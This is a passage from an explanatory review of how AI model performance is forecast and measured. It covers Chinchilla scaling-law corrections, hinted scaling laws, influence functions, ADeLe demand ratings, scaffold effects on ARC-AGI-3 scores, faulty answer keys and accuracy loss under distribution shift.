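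Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The DeepMind team had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone shifts the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. Their fitting software had also stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop made the uncertainty ranges for the constants far too narrow; ranges that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Under the 2022 formula, the optimum was about 70 training tokens per parameter, but the team had used 20 for Chinchilla, based on two other methods. With the new constants, the optimum is about 20, which agrees with those methods.

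*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinchilla's published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from the counts implied by the published model designs. Refitting the scaling law with three different sets of counts did not meaningfully change its constants or the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model, which distorts small models most, had a larger effect. The exponent on model size then ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

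### How far the curve can be extended

A scaling law can fit existing training runs well and still predict larger ones badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the reconstructed DeepMind data and found a good match, including for the largest runs. Li and Maddison then fitted the formula to only the low-compute runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute as any in the fit. These predictions were worse, and got worse still as the gap in compute grew.

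Forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss are uncertain partly because very different constants in a scaling law can fit the same training runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting procedure to four published collections of runs, then searched for other constants that fit at least as well. They extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each collection. Estimates of the compute needed for a given loss then differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection. A developer who sees only one curve might plan for one month of training when the data are equally consistent with a year. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that reports the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits.

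The constants also depend on choices that have little to do with the models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the irreducible term changed the size exponent by nearly a factor of two for six models of the Pythia family. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the constant A for models trained on Wikipedia was 239 under one experimental design and 4.26 million under another. A change in the exponent can partly offset a change in A, so the two curves may differ less than the values of A do, but neither value means much by itself.

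The formula itself may be wrong too. It adds the size and data terms, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the formula works well when size and data are balanced but is off by several percent when one is large and the other small. They added one exponent, k, that lets the terms interact:

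L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. On the researchers' own training runs at Meta, the change cut the average error for the largest held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70%. On another collection, the error fell only from 2.46% to 2.31%. For a loss of about 2, a 5% error amounts to 0.1, which is more than Chinchilla's entire model-size term.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

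Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, but users care whether the model solves their problem. When loss falls steadily, accuracy on a task can rise abruptly or not at all.

A model's score on multi-step problems can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even if its accuracy on each step improves gradually. Suppose a mathematics problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 50%, the model solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

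The loss is also an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by getting better at recipes and football reports while its arithmetic stays the same. On multiple-choice tests, a model is correct when it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. A larger model that has learned a popular misconception more thoroughly may therefore be less accurate despite its lower loss.

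Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such problems occur, using results on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%) as loss fell. On the other 28, accuracy declined, rose before falling again, jumped suddenly, or showed only noise or no trend.

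The choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can reverse a comparison between models trained on different text. Such models need a common validation text, because losses on different kinds of text are not comparable. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They used CoQA, a task in which a model answers a series of questions about a passage. Among models with equal loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama did better, but among models with equal loss on program code, those trained on C4 did better. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes code and C4 has very little, so a model trained on C4 has to be strong in general to match the other's loss on code.

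The 39% figure depends on how the experiments were run as well as on the 46 tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study, and some trends changed completely. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies differed in several details, including the number of answer choices. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Some of the "unpredictable" tasks may become predictable with better experiments.

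### When loss is a good guide to ability

Loss predicts accuracy much better when the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same text have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their size and architecture differ. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding and checks it on a few tasks that small models can already do. It compares two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, which differ in where they place the layers that keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Accuracy followed the same curve against loss for both versions.

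A developer can therefore use loss to choose between two architectures trained on the same text, but not between two sets of training text. Even with fixed data, the rule is only that models with equal loss will perform alike. It can't predict the accuracy of a model that reaches a lower loss than any before it, because nobody has yet measured accuracy at that loss.

The small models also have to be well tuned. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. They used the best results to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million parameters. With four settings tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 settings it was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models, with about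 8% coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

Even with tuning, extending the curve far beyond the data remained unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the measured sizes, but the estimates of the irreducible error, E, varied widely. At very large sizes the other terms almost vanish, so comparing two models there mostly means comparing two unreliable estimates of E.

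### Learning to forecast from past training runs

Researchers often predict accuracy from loss with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for random guessing, rises as loss falls, and then levels off. They fit a separate curve for each task, and the forecast is poor for tasks whose accuracy does not follow this shape.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the curve with a small neural network called NeuNeu, which learns from past training runs how accuracy tends to develop. They trained it on 144 runs, covering six model sizes and 24 sets of training text, with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu forecasts a model's accuracy from its accuracy so far, the amount of further training, and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of validation text. These probabilities contain more information than the average loss, which can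 be the same for a model that is mediocre on all texts and one that is excellent on some and terrible on others.

In the tests, NeuNeu used the first 20% of a new training run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which a developer would also have to predict. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

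Much of the improvement probably comes from using results from the early part of the run. A version of NeuNeu that used only past accuracy, with no information about loss, still beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten main tests. The full version did even better, so the token probabilities help too.

NeuNeu's forecasts are less accurate on some tasks than its overall average suggests. Its error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible ending for a short description. On BoolQ it was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 points from always predicting the average score in the training data. NeuNeu also needs results from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so it can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to start one larger than anything tried before.

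### Hinted scaling laws

Forecasting a larger model's accuracy from smaller models is hardest when the smaller models all score close to zero. Many curves fit these scores, and some of them rise steeply at slightly larger sizes. This matters for safety as well as planning, because a developer may want to know the size at which a model would acquire a dangerous ability.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a usable signal from weak models by giving them help. The amount of help is the hint level, H, and at H = 0 the test is unchanged. They used three kinds of hint:

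- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a worked solution. At H = 0.3, it sees the first 30%.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words blanked out. At H = 0.3, 70% of the words are missing.
- *Logit mixing* lets a stronger model influence each word. Before choosing a token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible one. The method adds H times the stronger model's scores to those of the model under test.

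Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored almost nothing without help. More help also had a similar effect to more compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted one formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute or of the number of parameters. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) produces the S-shape, l and u are the levels at which the curve starts and ends, and F is a minimum score. The β values determine the contributions of compute and hints.

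In a made-up example, accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and the expression inside σ is 2C + 10H − 48. A small model trained with 10²⁰ operations has C = 20. Without a hint, the expression is −8 and the model solves about 0.03% of the problems, too few to distinguish from zero on a normal test. A hint with H = 0.6 raises the expression to −2 and accuracy to 12%. A model trained with 1,000 times the compute has C = 23, so it reaches the same −2 and the same 12% accuracy without a hint.

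The researchers don't know the β values in advance, so they test several small models at many hint levels. Differences between hint levels show how much hints affect the scores, and comparing models at the same hint level shows the effect of compute. The researchers fit the formula to all the scores together, then set H to zero and C to the size of the planned model.

The best test used Delphi, a series of language models trained with the same recipe at 12 levels of compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, then forecast the score of one trained with 10²³ on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That model scored 25.9%. The forecast from logit mixing was within 3 points, while the forecast from an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low.

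Across Delphi and four other model families, averaging the forecasts from truncation and masking cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The tests were GSM8K, the mathematics competition AIME and the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. The ordinary method's worst forecast, based on two small Qwen2.5 models, was almost 100% on AIME for a large model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

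The 21-point figure does not apply to ordinary scaling laws in general, because the main comparison left out cases where every model scored above zero, which are easier for an ordinary law to predict. It also left out cases where every model scored zero. Only Delphi was a series of models built from one recipe, so the evidence for other families is weaker. The forecasts were also sensitive to chance. For logit mixing on Delphi, the average error was 3.3 points when most models had several copies trained from different random starting points, but 10.2 points with one copy of each.

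Some hints also fail because the model cannot use them. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations got at most 12% of the problems right even when given the entire worked solution, truncated only to remove the final answer. The method also needs problems with reliable worked solutions, which may become harder to find as tests move beyond what people can easily solve. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest using hints in safety tests of AI agents, for instance by replaying the first part of a successful attempt, but they have not tried it.

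### Tracing accuracy to the training data

Scaling laws account for the number of training tokens but not for differences among them. Developers therefore cannot use these laws to identify which documents enabled a model to answer a question, or which ones made it worse. Researchers call the search for these documents training-data attribution.

The most direct way to measure the effect of a training example is to remove it, retrain the model, and see how the model's answer changes. Doing this for each of five million examples takes five million training runs. The results can also be hard to interpret. Training the same model twice gives slightly different results by chance, and this difference can be larger than the effect of one example. If the training data contain two copies of a fact, removing either copy may change nothing, so both look useless even though removing both would change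 the answer.

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of leaving out an example without retraining. The formula for the influence of training example z on a test question q is

influence = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The gradient g(z) lists how much the loss on z would change if each parameter rose slightly, and g(q) is the same for the test question. H (unrelated to the hint level) is a table describing how the training loss curves as the parameters change. H⁻¹g(z) is the direction the parameters would move if z counted for slightly less in training, and multiplying it by g(q) gives the resulting change in the loss on the question. If the result is positive, the loss would rise, which means that z helped.

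Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts every house price as the average of four training prices: 100, 200, 300 and 600 thousand dollars. Leaving out the most expensive house lowers the prediction from 300 to 200, a fall of 100. An influence function estimates the change by assuming that the effect of a tiny reduction in that house's weight continues in a straight line, which gives (300 − 600)/4, a fall of 75. With thousands of houses, the two answers would be almost the same.

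The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but developers of large neural networks usually stop earlier. H is also too large to compute, because with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries. Practical methods therefore use rough substitutes. The simplest ignores H and compares the gradients directly, while others estimate H from a pass through the training data.

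*Datamodels* instead trains many models on random subsets of the data and records how each one answers a question. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the answer from which examples were in the subset. This measures real effects of training, but every subset requires another training run.

The same kind of retraining can be used to check influence functions. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) tests them on 100 versions of the small language model GPT-2, each trained on a random half of a set of Wikipedia text. For each version, the paper adds up the estimated influences of the examples it was trained on. If the estimates are good, ranking the versions by these totals should give nearly the same order as ranking them by their actual loss. Training 100 versions is affordable for GPT-2, but not for a model that costs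 millions of dollars to train.

### What attribution finds

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, asked whether the examples that influence functions pick out are related to what the model learned. They chose grammar rules, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and facts, such as the capital of Poland. For each one, they trained one model on all the text and another without the relevant sentences. If only the first model learned the rule or fact, the removed sentences were its source, and a good attribution method should find them.

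High-influence examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the rule or fact itself. How often they did depended on the method, the size of the model and what it was learning. Although the models were small, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the researchers scored only a sample of about five million sentences for each test, because scoring all the text would have taken too much computation.

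Results for larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. In another study, a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that stated a fact. This doesn't necessarily mean the influence method failed, because the text that states a fact most clearly may not be the text that changed the model most. But someone looking for the source of a false claim may do better to start with a keyword search.

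Influence scores also don't reliably predict what will happen if developers change the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in language models the scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing examples or giving them more weight. Sometimes what a model learns has no single source that developers could remove. In one experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, researchers deleted every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The model still learned that such phrases are acceptable, because it had seen related ones. To find out how removing a whole class of documents will affect accuracy, developers still have to train a model without them.

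## Task demands and the test itself

A test score depends on the model, how testers run it, and the questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from the mathematics competition AIME. The model would score lower on harder problems, and the 79.8% cannot be used to predict which problems it will solve.

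Accuracy can vary more between questions than between models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on a graduate economics exam. The best model answered 83.4% of the unaltered problems correctly and the worst 27.4%, while the success rate on individual problems ranged from 0.3% to 98.7%.

Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the two on 160 problems that ask for the likeliest explanation of something. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three-quarters of the models got right, but only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing, on problems that at least three-quarters got wrong. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the question, and testers can try to rate it before any model answers.

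### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues developed a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), published in *Nature* in 2026. It has 18 rubrics, each for rating a question from 0 to "5 or above" on one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge.

The remaining two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer the question. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, are harder than one but require no better arithmetic. *Atypicality* is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model might have memorised it. ADeLe also records *unguessability*, the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question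 with four options.

One question can score very differently on different rubrics. In a well-known psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

The language model GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a level for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. This suggests that people can understand the scales, but it doesn't show that the levels are right, since there is no true level to compare them with.

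The ratings also show that benchmarks often measure something other than what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with the ones they do measure, and found no overlap for nine of them. A set of civil service exam questions, for example, is meant to test logical reasoning but also requires a good deal of knowledge and several other abilities, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic.

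### From ratings to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on all the questions and drew a curve for each model and each demand, showing how success falls as the demand rises. Most questions make several demands at once, so to draw the curve for knowledge of natural science, they kept a level-3 science question only if none of its other demands was above 3. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this left about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions.

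The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama's was 4.3 for natural science, so it should get about half of the questions at that level right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Its plain accuracy on the same questions was 62%. If testers added 500 copies of every level-5 question, accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change.

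The 18 abilities together form a profile, which testers can compare with the demands of a new question. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, and the second ability is the reason. A simple formula turns each comparison into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand))

If a model's logic is at level 5 and the question needs level 3, p is 88%. If its knowledge is at level 2 and the same question needs level 5, p is 5%. The ordinary average of the two is 46%, which is too high because good logic doesn't supply a missing fact. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 20%. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) found that a mean between the ordinary average and the geometric mean ranked questions best.

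The profiles also help explain why models differ. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering were better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information, and answering questions about other people's minds. In both model families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model was little better than the second-largest in most abilities.

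### Predicting success on new questions

For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model. Each classifier uses a question's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these classifiers with a classifier that uses numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text.

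Their measure of quality, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model's average accuracy also scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same probability. These are the results averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

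| Classifier | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word summaries | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, ADeLe only matches the fine-tuned language model, though it trains in four seconds on a laptop instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. Its advantage over that model grows as the questions become less familiar. Its probabilities are also well calibrated, differing from the true success rate by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But on a new benchmark, it ranks about one pair of questions in four in the wrong order.

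Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on *familiar* tasks. AUROC is not the share of correct predictions, and for GPT-4o on new tasks it was 0.852.

Predictions for the reasoning models got much worse on new benchmarks. The prediction score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710, while the score for GPT-4o fell only to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues think predictions are weaker on unfamiliar material mainly because the training questions aren't varied enough. These questions leave many combinations of demands uncovered, and too few are hard enough to show where the best models fail. The shortage of hard questions will matter more for the much stronger models released since, unless researchers add harder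 ones.

### Item response theory and factor analysis

ADeLe takes much of its mathematics from *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for scoring human tests. The simplest form of the theory uses the formula above, with one overall difficulty for each question instead of the separate demands.

A test-taker with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of getting a question of difficulty 1 right and a 27% chance of getting one of difficulty 3 right. Statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who answered which questions correctly. More elaborate models allow for lucky guesses, or for questions that separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others.

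The standard method cannot predict the result on a new question, because it cannot estimate the question's difficulty until somebody has answered it. ADeLe instead rates a question's demands from its text. The linear logistic test model, a variant of the standard method that predates ADeLe, can also handle new questions because it calculates difficulty from their demands, but it gives each test-taker only one overall ability score.

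*Factor analysis* identifies groups of tests on which the same test-takers tend to do well and treats each group as a sign of an underlying ability. The ADeLe Team argues that this suits people better than AI. If every current model can write grammatical English, grammar explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis won't detect it. A new generation of models can therefore change the list of abilities. One study of language models found three factors, another found only one, and an analysis by the research group Epoch AI found two. These studies also used different benchmarks, which could explain some of the disagreement.

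An ADeLe profile uses only one model's results, so adding other models does not change it. But researchers chose the 18 scales in advance, so the profile leaves out any ability they didn't think of. It also depends somewhat on the set of questions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the questions where one demand dominates makes each curve sensitive to which demands occur together.

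### Weaknesses of ADeLe

Much of ADeLe's predictive power may come from the format of the questions. A classifier that used only volume, atypicality and unguessability reached 0.742 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.839 for the full version. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that benchmarks are badly designed. The result also makes it less certain that the ability profiles explain success. A classifier that used all the other ratings reached 0.827, so the two sets of ratings contain much of the same information, and these results don't establish which matters more.

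Prediction does not need all the scales, since six ratings were enough to reach 0.811. For questions that mainly demanded spatial reasoning, higher ratings did not go with more failures, so the spatial reasoning scale may not measure difficulty.

High ability scores depend partly on an assumption, because the ratings stop at "5 or above" but some models score well above 5. To extend the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give this point half the total weight in the fit. A score of 7 is therefore much less certain than a score of 3.

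The meaning of the levels is also questionable. The supplement defines them by how many people one would need to ask to be likely to get a correct answer. At level 4, a group of 10,000 should have a better than 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly, which implies that only about 3 people in 10,000 can solve the question. Most schoolchildren can say where Sally will look for her marble, so that question doesn't fit this description.

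Zhou and colleagues expect to reduce some of the remaining prediction errors by adding demands that the rubrics miss and by splitting up the top level. Other errors come from the tests, because a model may guess correctly or have memorised the answer. Mistakes by the software that grades the answers and rates the demands add noise that makes the predictions look worse than they are.

Models can also give different answers when they run twice on the same question, or when its wording changes slightly. Two wordings of a question normally get the same ADeLe ratings, so ADeLe cannot predict the effect of the wording.

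### How much the prompt matters

The economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* gives a sense of how large such effects can be. The experimenters added a red herring, a piece of irrelevant information, to some versions of each problem. They also asked for an explanation in some cases and not in others. Average accuracy over the 38 models was:

| | Original problem | With a red herring |
|---|---|---|
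| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | about 49% |

(The last figure follows from the overall average of 52.5%.) Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 7 points on the original problems, and the red herring lowered it by 12 to 13 points. The benefit of explaining may be larger than 7 points, because 61% of the models' answers to the original problems included an explanation even when the prompt didn't ask for one.

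Answers also varied by chance. Each model answered every problem in five separate rounds, and on the original problems, when not asked to explain, it changed its answer 0.7 times on average. Such random changes partly cancel out in an average over thousands of answers, but a red herring lowers the average.

### How much the scaffold matters

A model that works through many steps needs software around it, which developers call a scaffold or harness. The scaffold passes the model its instructions, carries out its actions and controls which parts of its earlier work it can still access. On long tasks, the scaffold can greatly change the model's score.

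ARC-AGI-3 tests models on interactive puzzles without giving the rules or the goal. A model has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and retain what it has learned. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI got 38.3% from the same model by keeping its reasoning between steps and summarising old material instead of cutting it off.

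Later models showed similar gaps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% on the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% with a "provider adapter" for OpenAI's models. The lower-scoring run used the maximum reasoning effort, so a lack of thinking time does not explain its score. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. It also reached 100%, but this again required an adapter, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

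| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up for OpenAI's models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% | 30.5 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |

Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 55 points on the standard set-up and 62 on OpenAI's, more than the change of set-up added for any of the models. Sol failed most of the test even with a set-up that suited it. Constantin's (2026) headline on the GPT-6 result, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself and the set-ups may have changed between models.

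François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would rule out scaffolds that are custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This is reasonable for finding out what a customer could achieve. The standard set-up is better for comparing models under equal conditions, although it can still favour a model whose developers happened to build it for that set-up.

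To measure what share of the differences in scores comes from the model, the scaffold, the prompt and chance, testers would have to vary the first three independently and repeat each combination. With three models, two scaffolds, five prompts and ten repetitions, they would have to run the test 300 times. The economics experiment varied the model and the prompt and repeated each question, but it did not compare scaffolds. The ARC-AGI-3 results cover different models and scaffolds but not different prompts.

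Even a complete experiment would not give each factor a share of the variation in scores that holds everywhere, because the shares depend on which models are tested. Most of the variation will come from prompts and scaffolds if the models are about equally good, but the choice of model will appear to matter most if one is far weaker than the rest. The factors also interact. For example, the same kind of scaffold adds 37 points to one model's score and 30 to another's.

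### Wrong answer keys

A test can also mark a correct answer as wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in tau-bench, where a model acts as a customer-service agent and must follow company rules while changing bookings. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Of 99 physics questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. They chose questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the rate for the whole exam may differ.

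Suppose that a share w of the answer key is wrong. For a model with true accuracy a that never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key,

measured accuracy = a × (1 − w)

If 16% of the answers in the key are wrong (w = 16%), a perfect model scores 84%. Two models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score about 80% and 76%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to about 4. A model that scores above 84% must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key or had seen the key in training.

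A small error rate in a test's answer key matters most for the best models. If 2% of the key is wrong and a model's true accuracy is 97%, the model scores about 95%. About 40% of its apparent errors are then on questions with a faulty key, and a developer who trains the model to match the key on those questions will make it worse.

The effect of the errors is harder to calculate for tau-bench, because a faulty task may fail an agent that acted correctly or pass one that acted incorrectly. If all 24 faulty tasks marked correct behaviour as wrong, a perfect agent would score 52%.

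### Easy questions and consistency

The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard for nearly everyone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each model answers without outside tools or an agent scaffold.

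Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, and they found a correct answer within four tries for every group of variants. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

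Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the stricter score is the relevant one for a company that wants to automate a task without supervision, because a single failure may cause trouble.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less on those questions than on questions about text and symbols, presumably because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts. The 73% depends on how many of the questions use pictures, so it doesn't measure how often vision fails.

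The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted the failure to look absurd to a human reader. The exam is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but unsuitable for estimating the error rate in ordinary use.

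ADeLe can represent such failures because its curves do not have to start at 100%. Zhou and colleagues suggest reading a curve's height at level 0 as the model's basic reliability, regardless of the task's demands. But ADeLe version 1 covers only text and contains no questions with zero demand on every scale, so this height has to be estimated by extending the curve downwards. Humanity's First Exam tests models directly on easy questions, including the visual ones where they made most of their mistakes.

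## Why accuracy changes after deployment

A model can lose accuracy after deployment because the cases it is used on differ from those it was tested on. Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to estimate patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) recounts that Wong and colleagues found the model performed "substantially worse" in use than the vendor had claimed. Such a gap could arise because a hospital treats sicker patients than those in the vendor's data, or because its doctors order tests for different reasons, so that the same record means something different. The vendor may also have measured success more favourably, in which case the model's accuracy did not fall.

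### Changed cases and changed answers

Accuracy can change after deployment because different cases arrive or because the right answer for the same case changes. Suppose a bank's fraud detector starts to receive many more foreign purchases. If these have always been harder to judge, its error rate rises even though fraud itself has not changed. This is a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs X. Suppose instead that criminals start making small supermarket purchases, which used to be innocent. The right answer for the same input has then changed, which is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each answer Y given the inputs.

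If P(Y|X) stays the same, the old labelled examples are still correct, and developers can retrain on them, giving more weight to the kinds that have become more frequent. If P(Y|X) changes, some of the old labels are now wrong, and developers need new examples. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that changes in P(X) are common in computer vision, where people label different images consistently, and that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tabular data, which often leaves out variables that affect the answer.

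A large change in the inputs does not always reduce accuracy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier on images from two new sites. The images from both sites differed greatly from the original ones, but performance fell substantially at only one. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), fraud detectors got steadily worse over four periods without retraining. Their F1 score, which falls with both missed frauds and false alarms, dropped by 24–30%. The paper attributes this to changed inputs, because a statistical test found no significant change in P(Y|X), the probability of fraud given the inputs. But such a test can miss a real change, especially when fraud is rare.

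### Splitting a rise in error

Suppose that before deployment 80% of a model's cases are easy, with a 5% error rate, and 20% are hard, with a 30% error rate. The overall error rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

After deployment, half the cases are hard, and the model gets 40% of the hard ones wrong:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

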